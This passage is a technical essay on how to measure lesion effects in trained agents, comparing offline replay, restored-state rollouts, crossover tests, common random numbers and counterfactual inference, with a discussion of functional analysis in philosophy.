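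Parts of the network used only for recovery are harder to find. If an intact driving agent drifts to the edge of the road once in 500 trips, a recording of 100 trips has about an 82% chance of containing no such drift. A researcher can improve coverage by nudging the agent off course while recording, but this helps only with the kinds of error the researcher thinks to cause.

### A robot that passed its offline checks

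*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes a reduced version of a robot controller that did almost as well as the original on recorded data but failed completely in closed loop. The original was a 12-layer version of Octo, a general-purpose network for controlling robot arms. Jia kept eight of the layers, leaving 86% of the whole network's parameters, and trained the reduced network for 300,000 steps to match the original's internal activity and to predict recorded robot actions.

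For the offline checks, Jia used 600 held-out recordings, 200 from each of three datasets in the training mixture. The compressed network's accuracy was 0.996 times the original's for gripper actions and 1.000 times for the direction of arm movement. On three datasets outside the training mixture, the compressed network was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

In the closed-loop test, a simulated arm had to put an eggplant in a basket. The original network succeeded in 40 of 72 episodes and the compressed one in none. Jia recorded the stages of the task for 24 of the starting conditions:

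| Network | Moved the object | Grasped it | Held it for five steps | Brought it to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Compressed | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Compressed, 5,000 more training steps | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Compressed, 5,000 more steps with added data | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The compressed network usually moved the eggplant and often grasped it, but never got it to the basket. We can't conclude from these counts that the network had lost the ability to carry an object, because it may have grasped the eggplant in positions where the original network would also have struggled.

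Jia tried four remedies, and none worked. More training on the same data left success at zero, even after 10,000 steps. Adding recordings from Bridge, a dataset closer to the task, brought the gripper and rotation commands closer to the original's on average, but success stayed at zero.

The other two remedies targeted the arm's height. On four episodes, the compressed network's vertical commands averaged 6.7 mm per step lower than the original's. Jia tried six sizes of constant upward correction and never got more than one success in 36. The same corrections did affect the original network, whose successes fell from 19 of 36 to none at 8 mm. Jia then set a minimum on the vertical command once the gripper began to close, and success stayed between 0 and 2 of 36. The low commands were therefore not the whole problem. They were also not a fixed-state effect, because they came from closed-loop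 runs matched only by starting scene.

The repair replaced half of the training data with 324 successful episodes that the original network had produced in the simulator. After 8,000 steps of this training, the compressed network succeeded in 18 of 36 episodes on new scenes, compared with 17 of 36 for the original, so eight layers were enough for the task. The same amount of training without those episodes left success at or near zero.

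Jia's interpretation is that the compressed network had probably lacked training on the states it reached. The new episodes differed from the old data in covering states that the original network reached, showing the simulator's own scenery, and including only successes. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

The case is good evidence that reassuring offline scores can coexist with total failure, but it is weaker evidence about lesions and replay. The compressed network was smaller and retrained, not lesioned. The offline checks scored each network separately against the recorded actions, which is coarser than comparing the two networks' actions directly. Two networks that each predict 90% of actions correctly could still disagree on 20% of the frames. The recordings also came from the training datasets, while the closed-loop test ran in a simulator, so the change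 of surroundings may have caused part of the collapse.

Fixed-trajectory replay of the original network's simulator episodes would help separate these explanations. If the compressed network chose different actions in the replayed states, the standard checks would have missed a fault that a direct comparison could find. If it chose the same actions throughout, the fault would lie in states that only the compressed network reaches.

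### When recordings predict closed-loop results

Recordings can be a useful guide to what an agent needs. *POKE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested robot controllers that divide their camera images into 512 pieces, called tokens. To make the controllers faster, it removed all but 32 of the tokens partway through the network, without retraining. This is similar to a lesion, except that it removed information about the current scene, and the choice of tokens changed from moment to moment.

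They estimated each token's importance from recorded demonstrations, by how much the controller's action would change if the average token from the same camera replaced it. A small separate network learned to predict these scores, and a further rule avoided keeping near-duplicates. They then ran the controllers in simulation on four sets of tasks, with 500 episodes per set:

| Controller | All 512 tokens | 32 selected tokens | 32 random tokens |
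|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.70% | 95.15% | 19.55% |
| π0.5 | 96.50% | 90.80% | 17.60% |

The selection worked well in closed loop, especially for OpenVLA-OFT. The rule against near-duplicates contributed along with the importance scores, since success for π0.5 was only 79.05% without the rule. For both controllers, success fell most on the set of long tasks, from 93.4% to 88.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 92.4% to 76.4% for π0.5. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though the long tasks may also require more visual information.

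Lee and colleagues also used replay to test whether feedback was the reason that dropped tokens tended to stay dropped in a version of their method that used less compute. In that version, the controller scored the tokens while most of them were already missing, then used the scores to choose which tokens to keep for the next frame. To remove the effect of earlier choices, the researchers replayed 3,157 recorded frames and kept a random set of tokens on each. The scoring still reselected 59% of that set, compared with 6% expected by chance. The missing tokens were therefore biasing the scores even without feedback, and in closed loop that bias carried over from one frame to the next.

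A more ambitious use of recordings is to estimate the closed-loop effect of removing a component without running the agent again. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, did this for an agent built around a language model. Their agent writes down a condition it wants to make true, takes an action, and checks whether the condition now holds. To estimate the effect of removing the check, the researchers multiplied the agent's score by the share of completed steps on which its first attempt had passed. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the estimated score fell from 59.2 to 15.7. (They removed part of the program around the language model, so this is not a lesion of a neural network either.)

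Jeong and colleagues call such estimates an optimistic bound, because an unchecked error could lead to further errors that the recording does not contain. The estimates probably are too optimistic, but feedback can also help an agent recover, which would make them too pessimistic. Jeong and colleagues also consider the estimates useful for judging which components matter most. This seems reasonable when the differences are large, but the ranking could be wrong if errors compound much more after the loss of one component than another.

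### Replaying actions instead of observations

Replaying actions instead of observations tests whether success depends on adjusting to what happens. The researcher sends a recorded series of actions back into the environment, which responds as usual, but no network uses the new observations to choose actions.

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, ran this test on an agent that controlled a rotating cylinder in a water channel. One task was to increase the drag on the cylinder, and the other was to reduce it. The agent received measurements of the drag and the motor, and a detailed picture of the flow behind the cylinder. The researchers recorded the agent's rotation commands and replayed each one-minute series five times. In a separate experiment, they trained agents without the picture of the flow.

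| Task | Agent acting on observations | Recorded actions replayed | Agent trained without flow picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | 25.5% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Reduce drag | 32.4% | 32.1% | 31.4% |

The recorded actions alone nearly reproduced the agent's results, so feedback mattered little to average drag under these conditions. Agents needed the flow picture to learn how to increase drag, but a fixed series of commands could then achieve most of the increase without it. A researcher who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the trained agent relies on the flow picture from moment to moment. This is another reason to keep training-time ablations separate from lesions.

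Feedback did have some effect. Across all stages of training, the agent increased drag by about 3 percentage points more than the replayed actions did, although this estimate comes from only three training runs. The rise and fall of drag within an episode also differed more between the agent and the replays than among the replays. The researchers let the water settle for a minute before each trial and did not test how well the recorded actions worked after a disturbance.

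In a simulator, replaying recorded actions can test whether an agent needs feedback only if the starting conditions or random numbers differ from those in the recording. If both are identical, the same actions will produce the same episode, however much the agent would need feedback under other conditions. A successful replay does not rule out the closed-loop confound for a particular lesion, because a lesioned agent still receives observations. If an early mistake leads to an unfamiliar observation, the agent may respond with an action the intact agent never took in the recording.

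## Rollouts from restored states

Restored-state rollouts show where two networks' choices lead, whereas replay only compares those choices step by step. The researcher saves the simulator's state partway through an episode, restores it as often as needed, and lets a chosen policy continue from there in closed loop. Both agents can then start from the same situation, even if only one of them would have reached it on its own.

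Restored states can also be used for comparisons outside lesion experiments. *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, part of the documentation for the robotics simulator MagBotSim, suggests using saved states to compare motion planners from the same starting configuration. A lesion experiment compares the intact and lesioned networks instead.

### What a snapshot has to contain

A snapshot is a saved copy of everything that affects what happens next. The visible scene is only part of this. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, describe a training method that repeatedly returns simulators to earlier states, and they list what they had to save. For robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the list includes:

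- the positions and velocities of the joints, the simulation time, and other quantities that the simulator uses internally or shows to the agent
- the state of the random-number generator
- the number of steps taken so far and the running totals for the episode
- the statistics that the program uses to rescale observations and rewards

If the snapshot omits any of these, the resulting change in behavior can look like an effect of the lesion. For example, if the step counter returns to zero, the agent gets extra time to finish. If the rescaling statistics have changed since the snapshot, the network receives different numbers for the same scene.

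For Atari video games, Lu and colleagues saved the emulator's state, including the random numbers that decide whether it repeats the agent's last action. They also saved the buffer of recent frames. Their agent judges motion from four frames at once, so restoring a game with the wrong frames in the buffer could make a ball appear to move in the wrong direction. Depending on the task, the snapshot may also need other hidden counters. For example, if a puzzle is solved only after two objects have touched for three seconds, the snapshot has to include how long they have been touching.

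To restore an agent built on a language model, a researcher must restore the state of its environment as well as the conversation. If the agent deleted a file on its third turn, and the researcher restores the transcript but starts with fresh files, the transcript won't match the disk. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) therefore saves the whole execution state, including tools and memory, just before the simulated user replies, so that the researchers can continue the same conversation with different replies.

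The snapshot should also include the agent's internal state, which can include recurrent memory and actions the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. Some robot policies plan ten movements at a time, so a snapshot taken after the fourth has six left in the queue. If the lesioned network takes over at that point, the researcher has to decide whether it carries out those six movements first or discards them and plans again.

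An experimenter can check a snapshot for missing pieces by letting the intact agent run on after the snapshot is taken, then restoring the snapshot and running the agent again with the same random numbers. If the two runs differ, either the snapshot is incomplete or the computation does not repeat exactly. Some differences are unavoidable. According to the documentation for Genesis World, another robot simulator, saving and loading a state is accurate only to about single precision, or roughly seven significant digits. A tiny error in position rarely matters in open space, but it can change whether a ball hits the edge of a paddle.

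### The crossover test

A crossover test asks whether an agent fails because of what it does now or because of where its earlier actions have left it. The researcher takes snapshots from both agents' episodes and lets both policies continue from each. Write $Y(p,q)$ for the average outcome when policy $p$ continues from states that policy $q$ reached. The four averages form a two-by-two table, and the total gap divides in two ways:

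$$Y(I,I) - Y(L,L) = \underbrace{[Y(I,I) - Y(L,I)]}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{[Y(L,I) - Y(L,L)]}_{\text{states}},$$

$$Y(I,I) - Y(L,L) = \underbrace{[Y(I,L) - Y(L,L)]}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{[Y(I,I) - Y(I,L)]}_{\text{states}}.$$

Take the corridor agent whose lesion damages both turning and door opening. If the researcher saves every episode just after the turn, the success rates are:

| Policy that continues | From the intact agent's states | From the lesioned agent's states |
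|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.855 | 0.18 |
| Lesioned | 0.19 | 0.04 |

These are the four rates behind the two exact divisions of the loss, and here they required only one lesion.

The results depend on how the researcher chooses snapshots. If the researcher saves only episodes that reach the door, both entries in the top row become 0.90 and both in the bottom row become 0.20. The comparison then measures skill at the door but misses the damage to turning, because every saved episode got past the junction. Saving every episode at a fixed step keeps the lost episodes in the comparison.

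After the restored moment, the loop is closed again and the two agents' situations soon differ, so the policy part of the gap is not a fixed-state effect. Stopping each rollout after a few steps limits this divergence. A one-step rollout from the same state and memory compares single decisions, as replay does, but also shows their immediate consequences.

### Lesions that cover part of an episode

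In the corridor table, the 0.18 entry comes from an agent whose lesion ended after the turn, and the 0.19 entry comes from one whose lesion began at that point. A researcher can also run either kind of agent without the full crossover.

Applying a lesion for $k$ steps and then lifting it shows whether the harm from those steps lasts. This agent is hybrid $k$ from the performance difference lemma, and running it for successive values of $k$ measures the lemma's terms directly, without a second network to estimate values. Trying every step takes many runs, but binary search works for some failures. Suppose a lesioned agent drops a key at step 10, cannot go back for it, and finds a locked door at step 200. The agent gets through the door if the researcher lifts the lesion after step 9, but not after step 10. Binary search finds the faulty step in about eight runs, provided the random numbers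 stay the same and the failure is permanent.

Lifting a lesion restores the silenced units but does not undo what the network wrote to memory while they were silenced, so the agent may keep making mistakes. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes a restoration test for robot policies with a memory bank. The researchers clear the bank, let the policy run for a fixed period, and then restore a chosen component of the bank. They note that the bank refills from new observations during this period, so the policy is not without memory the whole time. They also decide in advance when to intervene and what to measure, so the outcome cannot influence either choice.

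Letting an agent start a task normally and lesioning it only from a chosen stage shows whether it needs the silenced part from then on. The same approach could be used on the compressed robot controller that Jia tested, which often grasped the eggplant but never brought it to the basket. Starting that controller from moments when the original had just made a good grasp would show whether the compressed one could carry the eggplant to the basket.

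*SimPT* (2026), a system that generates training data for robots, uses a related design. It saves a snapshot at each stage of a task. If the robot's policy fails, a programmed expert tries to finish from the latest stage, then from earlier ones, and finally from the beginning. If the expert succeeds from a stage, the task was still recoverable there. But the expert is a different program from the intact policy, so its success doesn't show that the intact policy would have recovered. SimPT also restores only failed episodes, which gives it one side of a crossover test.

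### A crossover test of a robot policy

In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a full crossover test to find out why a robot policy failed without information about its own arm. The full policy receives camera images, a written instruction and measurements of the arm's state, and produces ten actions at a time. On one group of simulated tasks, in which the robot handles a different object each time, the full policy succeeded in 99.6% of 500 episodes, compared with 18.2% for a version without the arm measurements. That version apparently learned without them from the start, so this is a training-time ablation, not a lesion, but the design would work equally well for a lesion.

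The open-loop results did not reveal the failure. On recorded demonstrations, the no-state policy's hand-position error was 0.93 to 1.03 times the full policy's. Chen and colleagues explain that the scenes were fixed, so the network could largely infer the arm's state from the images.

For the crossover test, they took snapshots from successful episodes of the full policy and failed episodes of the no-state policy, at matching time steps. One set came from the approach, just before the robot grasped the object, and the other from the grasp itself. Both policies then continued from every snapshot:

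| Snapshot taken | Policy that continues | From full policy's states | From no-state policy's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Full | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Approach | No-state | 38.9% | 5.6% |
| Grasp | Full | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Grasp | No-state | 50.0% | 5.6% |

In the approach set, the two policies differ by 94.4 percentage points when each continues from its own states. Changing the policy first accounts for 61.1 points, and then changing the states accounts for the other 33.3. Changing the states first accounts for only 5.6 points, and then changing the policy accounts for the other 88.8. The order matters for the same reason as in the corridor. In the grasp set, the policy accounts for 50.0 or 86.1 points, depending on the order, and the states account for the remaining 44.4 or 8.3.

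The individual success rates are easier to interpret than the divisions. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of attempts started from the approach states of failed episodes, so most of those episodes were still recoverable at that point. The no-state policy failed in 61.1% of attempts even when the full policy had made the approach. Most of the failures therefore came from what the no-state policy did from the approach onward, although it also did worse when its own earlier actions had set up the scene.

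Each percentage is based on only 36 continuations, from 18 snapshots with two sources of random noise each. The full policy's drop from 100.0% to 94.4% is a difference of two continuations, which could both have come from one snapshot. For the no-state policy's 38.9%, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 55% if all 36 continuations are independent, and about 20% to 61% if the two continuations from each snapshot always end the same way.

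Choosing snapshots by outcome also distorts the comparison. If one agent's snapshots come only from successes and another's only from failures, even two identical policies would seem to reach different states. In this experiment, the choice hardly affects the full policy's snapshots, because that policy almost always succeeds. But if the no-state policy continued from a fair sample of its own episodes, it should succeed about 18.2% of the time, its normal rate, instead of 5.6%. The states would then account for about 21 points in the first division instead of 33.3. This correction is rough, since 18 snapshots may not represent all the tasks. The full policy's rescues are stronger evidence, because starting from failed episodes should, if anything, put it in harder positions than average.

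Chen and colleagues conclude that the arm measurements themselves cause the difference, and tentatively suggest that the measurements help more by making the task easier to learn than by adding information. The crossover test supports the first claim better than the second, because it shows that the no-state policy controls the arm poorly but doesn't show what that policy failed to learn. To find out whether the full policy relies on the measurements from moment to moment, a researcher would have to overwrite them in the trained network and repeat the test.

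### Unfamiliar states and mismatched memory

A crossover test can put an agent in situations it would never reach on its own. Suppose a lesioned agent never leaves the first room of a maze, and fails to open a chest when started from a snapshot in the tenth room. The lesion has damaged chest opening, but repairing that alone would not raise the agent's current score. A researcher who reports the failure should also report how often each agent reaches the tenth room.

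The intact agent can have the opposite problem when started from the lesioned agent's states. If the lesioned robot has wedged its arm behind a shelf, the intact policy may fail to free it, either because no policy could or because its training never included that position. A programmed expert like the one in SimPT could help separate these explanations. If the expert can free the arm, the position was recoverable and the intact policy lacked the skill to do so.

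One advantage of snapshots from real episodes over states built by hand is that at least one policy has reached them. Editing a cup's coordinates to place it in a robot's hand could produce a state that no sequence of actions leads to, such as one where the cup is in the hand but the simulator's counters still record no contact.

Memory creates a further mismatch when one network takes over from another. Consider again an agent that sees a cue at step 10 and has to turn accordingly at step 50. A lesion stops it from storing the cue, and the intact network takes over from a snapshot at step 40. The researcher can set the intact network's memory in several ways:

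| Memory at the takeover | Does the intact network know the cue? | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the lesioned network | No | Recovery from the scene and the damaged memory together |
| Recomputed from the recorded observations | Yes | Recovery from the scene alone |
| Emptied | No | Recovery with no record of the past |

If the intact network turns correctly with recomputed memory but not with copied memory, the problem was in the memory and not in the agent's surroundings. A researcher who reported only the result with copied memory could easily attribute the failure to the states the lesioned agent had reached, and miss that the agent was in the right place.

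Memory from a different episode is worse, because it can be false. If the intact agent's memory records that it has picked up a key, but the restored state comes from an episode where the lesioned agent left the key behind, the agent may go straight to a locked door. The experimenter caused this failure by combining that memory with that state, and neither agent would have produced it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* also includes a test that replaces memory while holding the current input and everything else outside memory fixed. For one policy, the researchers replace the memory bank, its counters and its stream of inputs. For another, they regenerate a valid history instead of inventing one.

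Experimenters can copy memory between an intact network and its lesioned version because the two share all weights outside the lesion. Networks trained separately may store the same fact as different patterns of activity, so experimenters who ablate a component during training would usually need to recompute the memory instead of copying it. Language-model agents avoid this problem by keeping memory as text, but an intact model that continues a lesioned model's transcript may still treat the lesioned model's mistakes as facts.

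### Giving both agents the same luck

Even a perfect snapshot does not determine the random events that follow. In the argument about the first altered action, the intact and lesioned agents were assumed to face the same random events. In a simulator, a researcher can try to arrange this by giving both runs the same random numbers. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers, and *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) traces it to simulations in the 1950s.

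The benefit comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If the same episodes are hard for both agents, the covariance of their outcomes is positive and the difference varies less. Suppose the intact agent succeeds in 90% of episodes and the lesioned one in 80%. With independent luck, the variance of the difference for one pair is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. If shared luck makes the lesioned agent fail whenever the intact one does, the difference is 1 in a tenth of pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.09. Then 36 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 100 pairs with independent luck.

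Starting both runs from the same random seed, the number that initialises the generator, is often not enough to give them the same chance events. Most simulators draw every random number from one sequence. Suppose the lesioned agent opens a chest that the intact agent walks past, and the game uses one random number to choose what is inside. Every later random event in the lesioned agent's game then uses the number after the one it would have used. A monster that missed the intact agent may hit the lesioned one, even though the chest had nothing to do with the attack.

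Researchers who simulate epidemics have studied this problem closely. Their "agents" are simulated people, and they compare runs with and without an intervention such as a vaccine. According to *Noise-free comparison*, paired runs with a single random number generator stay matched until the intervention makes its first difference, then quickly lose their covariance. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, argue that this undermines the comparison, because the paired runs no longer differ only in the intervention and its effects. They recommend attaching each random number to a particular event. The program calculates the number from the seed and a label such as "monster 3, step 40", so an extra chest elsewhere cannot change it.

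To assign labels, a researcher must judge which events in two diverging episodes count as the same. If the lesioned agent reaches a room 20 steps late, the labels "monster 3, step 40" and "monster 3, first attack" pair events differently, and both are reasonable. If the researcher cannot rewrite the simulator, it still helps to use separate random number sequences for the agent's choices and the environment's events. Some sequences stay aligned without labels, such as one that supplies exactly one number per frame whatever the agent does.

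Even when runs are paired, the researcher needs to compare the intact agent with itself. Two intact runs from the same snapshot with the same random numbers should be identical, and any difference means that the restoration is faulty or has limited precision. Two intact runs from the same snapshot with different random numbers show how often chance alone changes the outcome. If such runs end differently for 12 of 100 snapshots, and an intact and a lesioned run end differently for 14 of 100, a changed outcome from one snapshot is poor evidence of damage. The lesion may still lower the average success rate, because chance should turn successes into failures as often as the reverse, while damage should mostly turn successes into failures. The researcher will need many more snapshots to show this.

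### When the environment cannot be restored

A researcher can't restore a physical robot, a live website or a hospital patient to an earlier state exactly. One alternative is counterfactual inference, which uses a recorded episode and a model of the environment to estimate what would have happened in that episode after a different action. The model must give the probability of each next state after each action. The record then gives partial information about the random events in that episode.

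Oberst and Sontag introduced a widely used version in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In their model, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\left\{\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + G_s\right\},$$

where each $G_s$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Each possible next state gets a score, and the one with the highest score occurs. The Gumbel distribution ensures that each state wins with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

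To apply this to a recorded step, a researcher can draw many sets of random numbers and keep those that produce the recorded next state. The researcher then puts a different action into the formula with the same numbers and counts how often each next state results. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) repeats this step by step to find small changes to a sequence of actions that would have led to a better outcome, and tests the method on records of cognitive behavioural therapy. In a lesion experiment, the damaged network would choose the actions instead.

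Suppose a gentle push opens a heavy door 30% of the time and a hard push opens it 60% of the time. In the recorded episode, the agent pushed gently and the door stayed shut. The probability that a hard push would have opened it in that episode depends on an assumption that data cannot test.

- If doors differ in stiffness, and any door that yields to a gentle push also yields to a hard one, the probability is $(0.6 - 0.3)/0.7$, or about 0.43. The Gumbel-max model gives this answer.
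- If each push is a fresh matter of chance, the probability is 0.60.
- If hard pushes tend to work on exactly those occasions when gentle ones fail, it can be as high as $0.6/0.7$, or about 0.86.

All of these fit the same success rates, because nobody can try both pushes on the same door at the same moment. Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel-max model partly for its counterfactual stability, which means that the recorded outcome stays the same unless the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the recorded one. For example, if the gentle push had opened the door, the hard push would have too. This is plausible for doors, but it is still an assumption, as is the noise monotonicity that Triantafyllou and colleagues relied on.

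Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the full range of possible counterfactual probabilities instead of choosing one model. In their example, the recorded step went from state 0 to state 1, though it could also have ended in state 0 or state 2. They ask what would have happened if the step had started from state 1, which normally leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. Without further assumptions, either counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2.

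Lally and colleagues find the 0.65 unreasonable because state 2 could have followed the recorded step and did not, which should not make it more likely in the alternative version. They therefore also assume that an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. In the example, this limits the probability of state 0 to at most 0.4 and that of state 2 to at most 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. On their test problems, their formulas were 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method. For a lesion study, a range that excludes zero effect would be more convincing than a precise figure from one model, though wide ranges at many steps can compound into a range too wide to be useful.

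The recorded episode also becomes less informative as the paths separate. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if no next state is possible in both the recorded step and the alternative one, the Gumbel-max model returns its ordinary probabilities for the alternative step. Suppose the intact agent turned right at a junction and the lesioned one would have turned left. If the rooms on the two sides don't overlap, the record of what happened on the right has no effect on the estimate for the left. From there on, the calculation is an ordinary simulation that the researcher could have run without the recording.

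Kazemi and colleagues respond by restricting the alternative paths to those that the record still influences, either at every step or at least once within a set number of steps. This restriction suits a doctor who wants to know how one patient's treatment might have gone better, but not a lesion experiment, because the researcher has to follow the damaged agent wherever its choices lead. The researcher can instead report the steps at which the record still had influence and treat the rest as a prediction from the model.

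The method also requires a good model of the environment. Tsirtsis and colleagues restrict it to a small number of distinct states and actions. A lesioned network that works from camera images would need a realistic image of every state it might have reached, and a simulator that could supply those images could probably also save and restore its own state.

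## What a lesion effect says about function

Replay and restored-state rollouts are both meant to remove the changes that a lesion causes in the agent's inputs. But an agent normally acts on its surroundings and responds to the results. If silencing a part leads the agent into worse situations, the part's function may have been to keep it out of them, and in that case the measurement should include the changed inputs.

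Researchers use both approaches, often without arguing for either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. The definition does not require the inputs to stay the same. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), researchers lesioned trained agents, let them run on their own, and asked which components were causally necessary. By contrast, *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tests models that predict people's choices. The researchers gave each model another participant's rewards, kept the recorded choices, and scored only the next prediction.

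### The argument for the total effect

The argument that changed inputs are no confound runs as follows:

1. A part's function is what it contributes to the agent's normal operation.
2. In an agent, some of that contribution passes through the environment.
3. Removing the part and letting the agent run measures the contribution.
4. So the total effect measures the part's function.

An agent's parts almost certainly work partly through the environment. The idea that a part's function is its contribution to the whole system also has a well-known defence in philosophy. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that a part has a function relative to an explanation of something the system can do. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise does not help explain this transport.

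Cummins's examples also suggest that a part's function can depend on its surroundings. In freshwater protozoans, a structure called the contractile vacuole expels excess water. Cummins thinks that if someone successfully moved these organisms to salt water, we would probably say the vacuole had lost its function, even though it had not changed.

Removing a part does not reliably measure its contribution, because the part can have a function even if removing it changes nothing. Cummins notes that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, although his right kidney could do the work alone.

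A large effect can be uninformative too. Cummins describes an assembly line, where we explain the finished product by the task at each station and the order of the tasks. If the line has no spare stations, stopping any one of them cuts output to zero, so the loss is the same whether the worker there fits doors or tightens bolts.

A defender of the total effect can reply that we can look at more than the final output. Half-finished cars will pile up in front of the stopped station, and an agent's trajectory may likewise show where things first went wrong. This fits with Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, which combines Cummins's account with the organisation of mechanisms in space and time. It is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the size of the total effect is enough to identify the function.

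"Normal operation" also needs explaining. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal function that Cummins's original definition does not supply. For a trained agent, "normal" could mean the conditions in which training shaped the part. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agrees with Cummins about what functional analysis is for, but thinks he was wrong to dismiss a structure's history altogether. "Normal" could also mean the conditions in which the agent runs now. If an agent trained among traps now works in a building without any, silencing its trap detector would harm its performance in the training environment but not in the building. A total effect therefore depends on the environment, which the researcher should name.

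A lesioned agent's deficits depend partly on how well its remaining parts work without the damaged one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate deficit reflects the disruption of other circuits, so it is a poor measure of what the region itself does.

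### The argument for equal inputs

In the opposing argument, a part's function is the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. The need for equal inputs follows from this definition, so the definition is the premise to test.

A component's function depends on its context as well as on what it does. In Cummins's example, stirring has different functions in different recipes, and even at different points in the same recipe, though the cook's movement may be identical. Similarly, a unit that responds to dark patches on the left might help one agent avoid holes and another find doorways, even if it follows the same rule in both.

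Supporters of equal inputs can answer part of this objection by tracing the unit's signal through the network during replay. If the unit becomes active and the agent turns right, the unit probably helps it turn away from dark patches. But the researcher has to look at the environment to learn whether those patches are holes or doorways.

Even when an agent receives the same inputs before and after a lesion, a change in its actions does not isolate what the lesioned part does. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers silence attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, and the amount varies with the input. They recommend stating what operation the part is thought to perform, then predicting where and when the lesion should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

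Ahissar and Assa (2016) raise a more radical objection in *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process*. They propose that perceiving an object is a process that runs in a loop through the brain, the moving sense organ and the object itself, and that a simplified experiment has to keep this loop intact. They predict that perception will suffer if an experimenter moves someone's eye or hand along a path recorded in an earlier session, because the movement no longer responds to what the person senses. If they are right, replay could destroy the process a researcher wants to study.

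The proposal is still a hypothesis, and Ahissar and Assa list experiments that could refute it. Their mathematical model suggests a reply for supporters of equal inputs. It has one equation for the environment, which gives the sensory signal, and two for the organism, which turn that signal into neural activity and then into movement. Even if perception involves all three, a researcher can test the organism's equations on chosen inputs.

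They built a robot on this plan. Its camera turns back and forth in front of a screen that is half dark and half grey, and it sends signals only when brightness changes. In their model of the robot,

$$\dot n = C_1 C_2\,\gamma\,\omega, \qquad \dot\omega = h(\omega, n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the contrast between the two halves, $\omega$ is the camera's turning speed, $n$ is the robot's single neural variable, and the dots mark rates of change. The camera's signal is $C_1\gamma\omega$, and $C_2$ sets how strongly $n$ responds to it. The system settles into a rhythm that depends on the contrast, so an observer can infer the contrast from the rhythm.

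Suppose a lesion halves $C_2$. Contrast and $C_2$ enter the equations only as a product, so in a closed-loop test the damaged robot moves exactly as an intact one would at half the contrast, for example at 0.45 instead of 0.9. If the researcher instead replays the intact robot's camera signals, $n$ changes half as fast as it should, which shows that the damage lies between the camera and the neural variable. These equations are simple enough that the researcher can work out either result from the other, but a network with millions of weights will usually require both tests.

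Ahissar and Assa's objection still partly applies to replay. An agent with blurred vision might misread a sign from across the street, then walk closer and read it correctly. Replay doesn't let it walk closer, so the misreading shows that its vision is worse, but not that it would fail to learn what the sign says.

### A unit that directs gaze

A driving agent might have a movable camera and a unit that turns it toward traffic lights. Lesioning this unit would make the agent drive through red lights. In a replay of the intact agent's recordings, where the lights are in view, the lesioned network would brake for them normally, and only its camera commands would be wrong.

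On the total-effect view, the unit helps the agent stop at red lights, while on the equal-inputs view it controls the camera and has no part in braking. These descriptions are compatible, but a researcher could misread either test. They might conclude from the closed-loop result that the unit recognises red lights, or from a replay that recorded only braking that it does nothing.

Ahissar and Assa would count camera movement as part of seeing, and some evidence from people supports them. They cite a patient who had been unable to move their eyes since birth, and whose head movements resembled normal eye movements but were slower. People whose eye muscles were partly paralysed for a short time described their vision as "weird, confusing and indescribable". As Ahissar and Assa acknowledge, these cases show that movement matters to vision, but not that the movement must respond to what the eye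 sees.

The same unit may also help the network interpret the picture. When a rat's whisker touches an object, objects in different places can bend the whisker's base in the same way, and the whisker's angle distinguishes them. A driving agent might similarly need to know where its camera is pointing to judge which lane a light belongs to. If the gaze unit supplies that information, silencing it could impair braking even in replay. The researcher can test this by letting the intact network steer the camera while the lesioned one drives.

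### A unit that drives exploration

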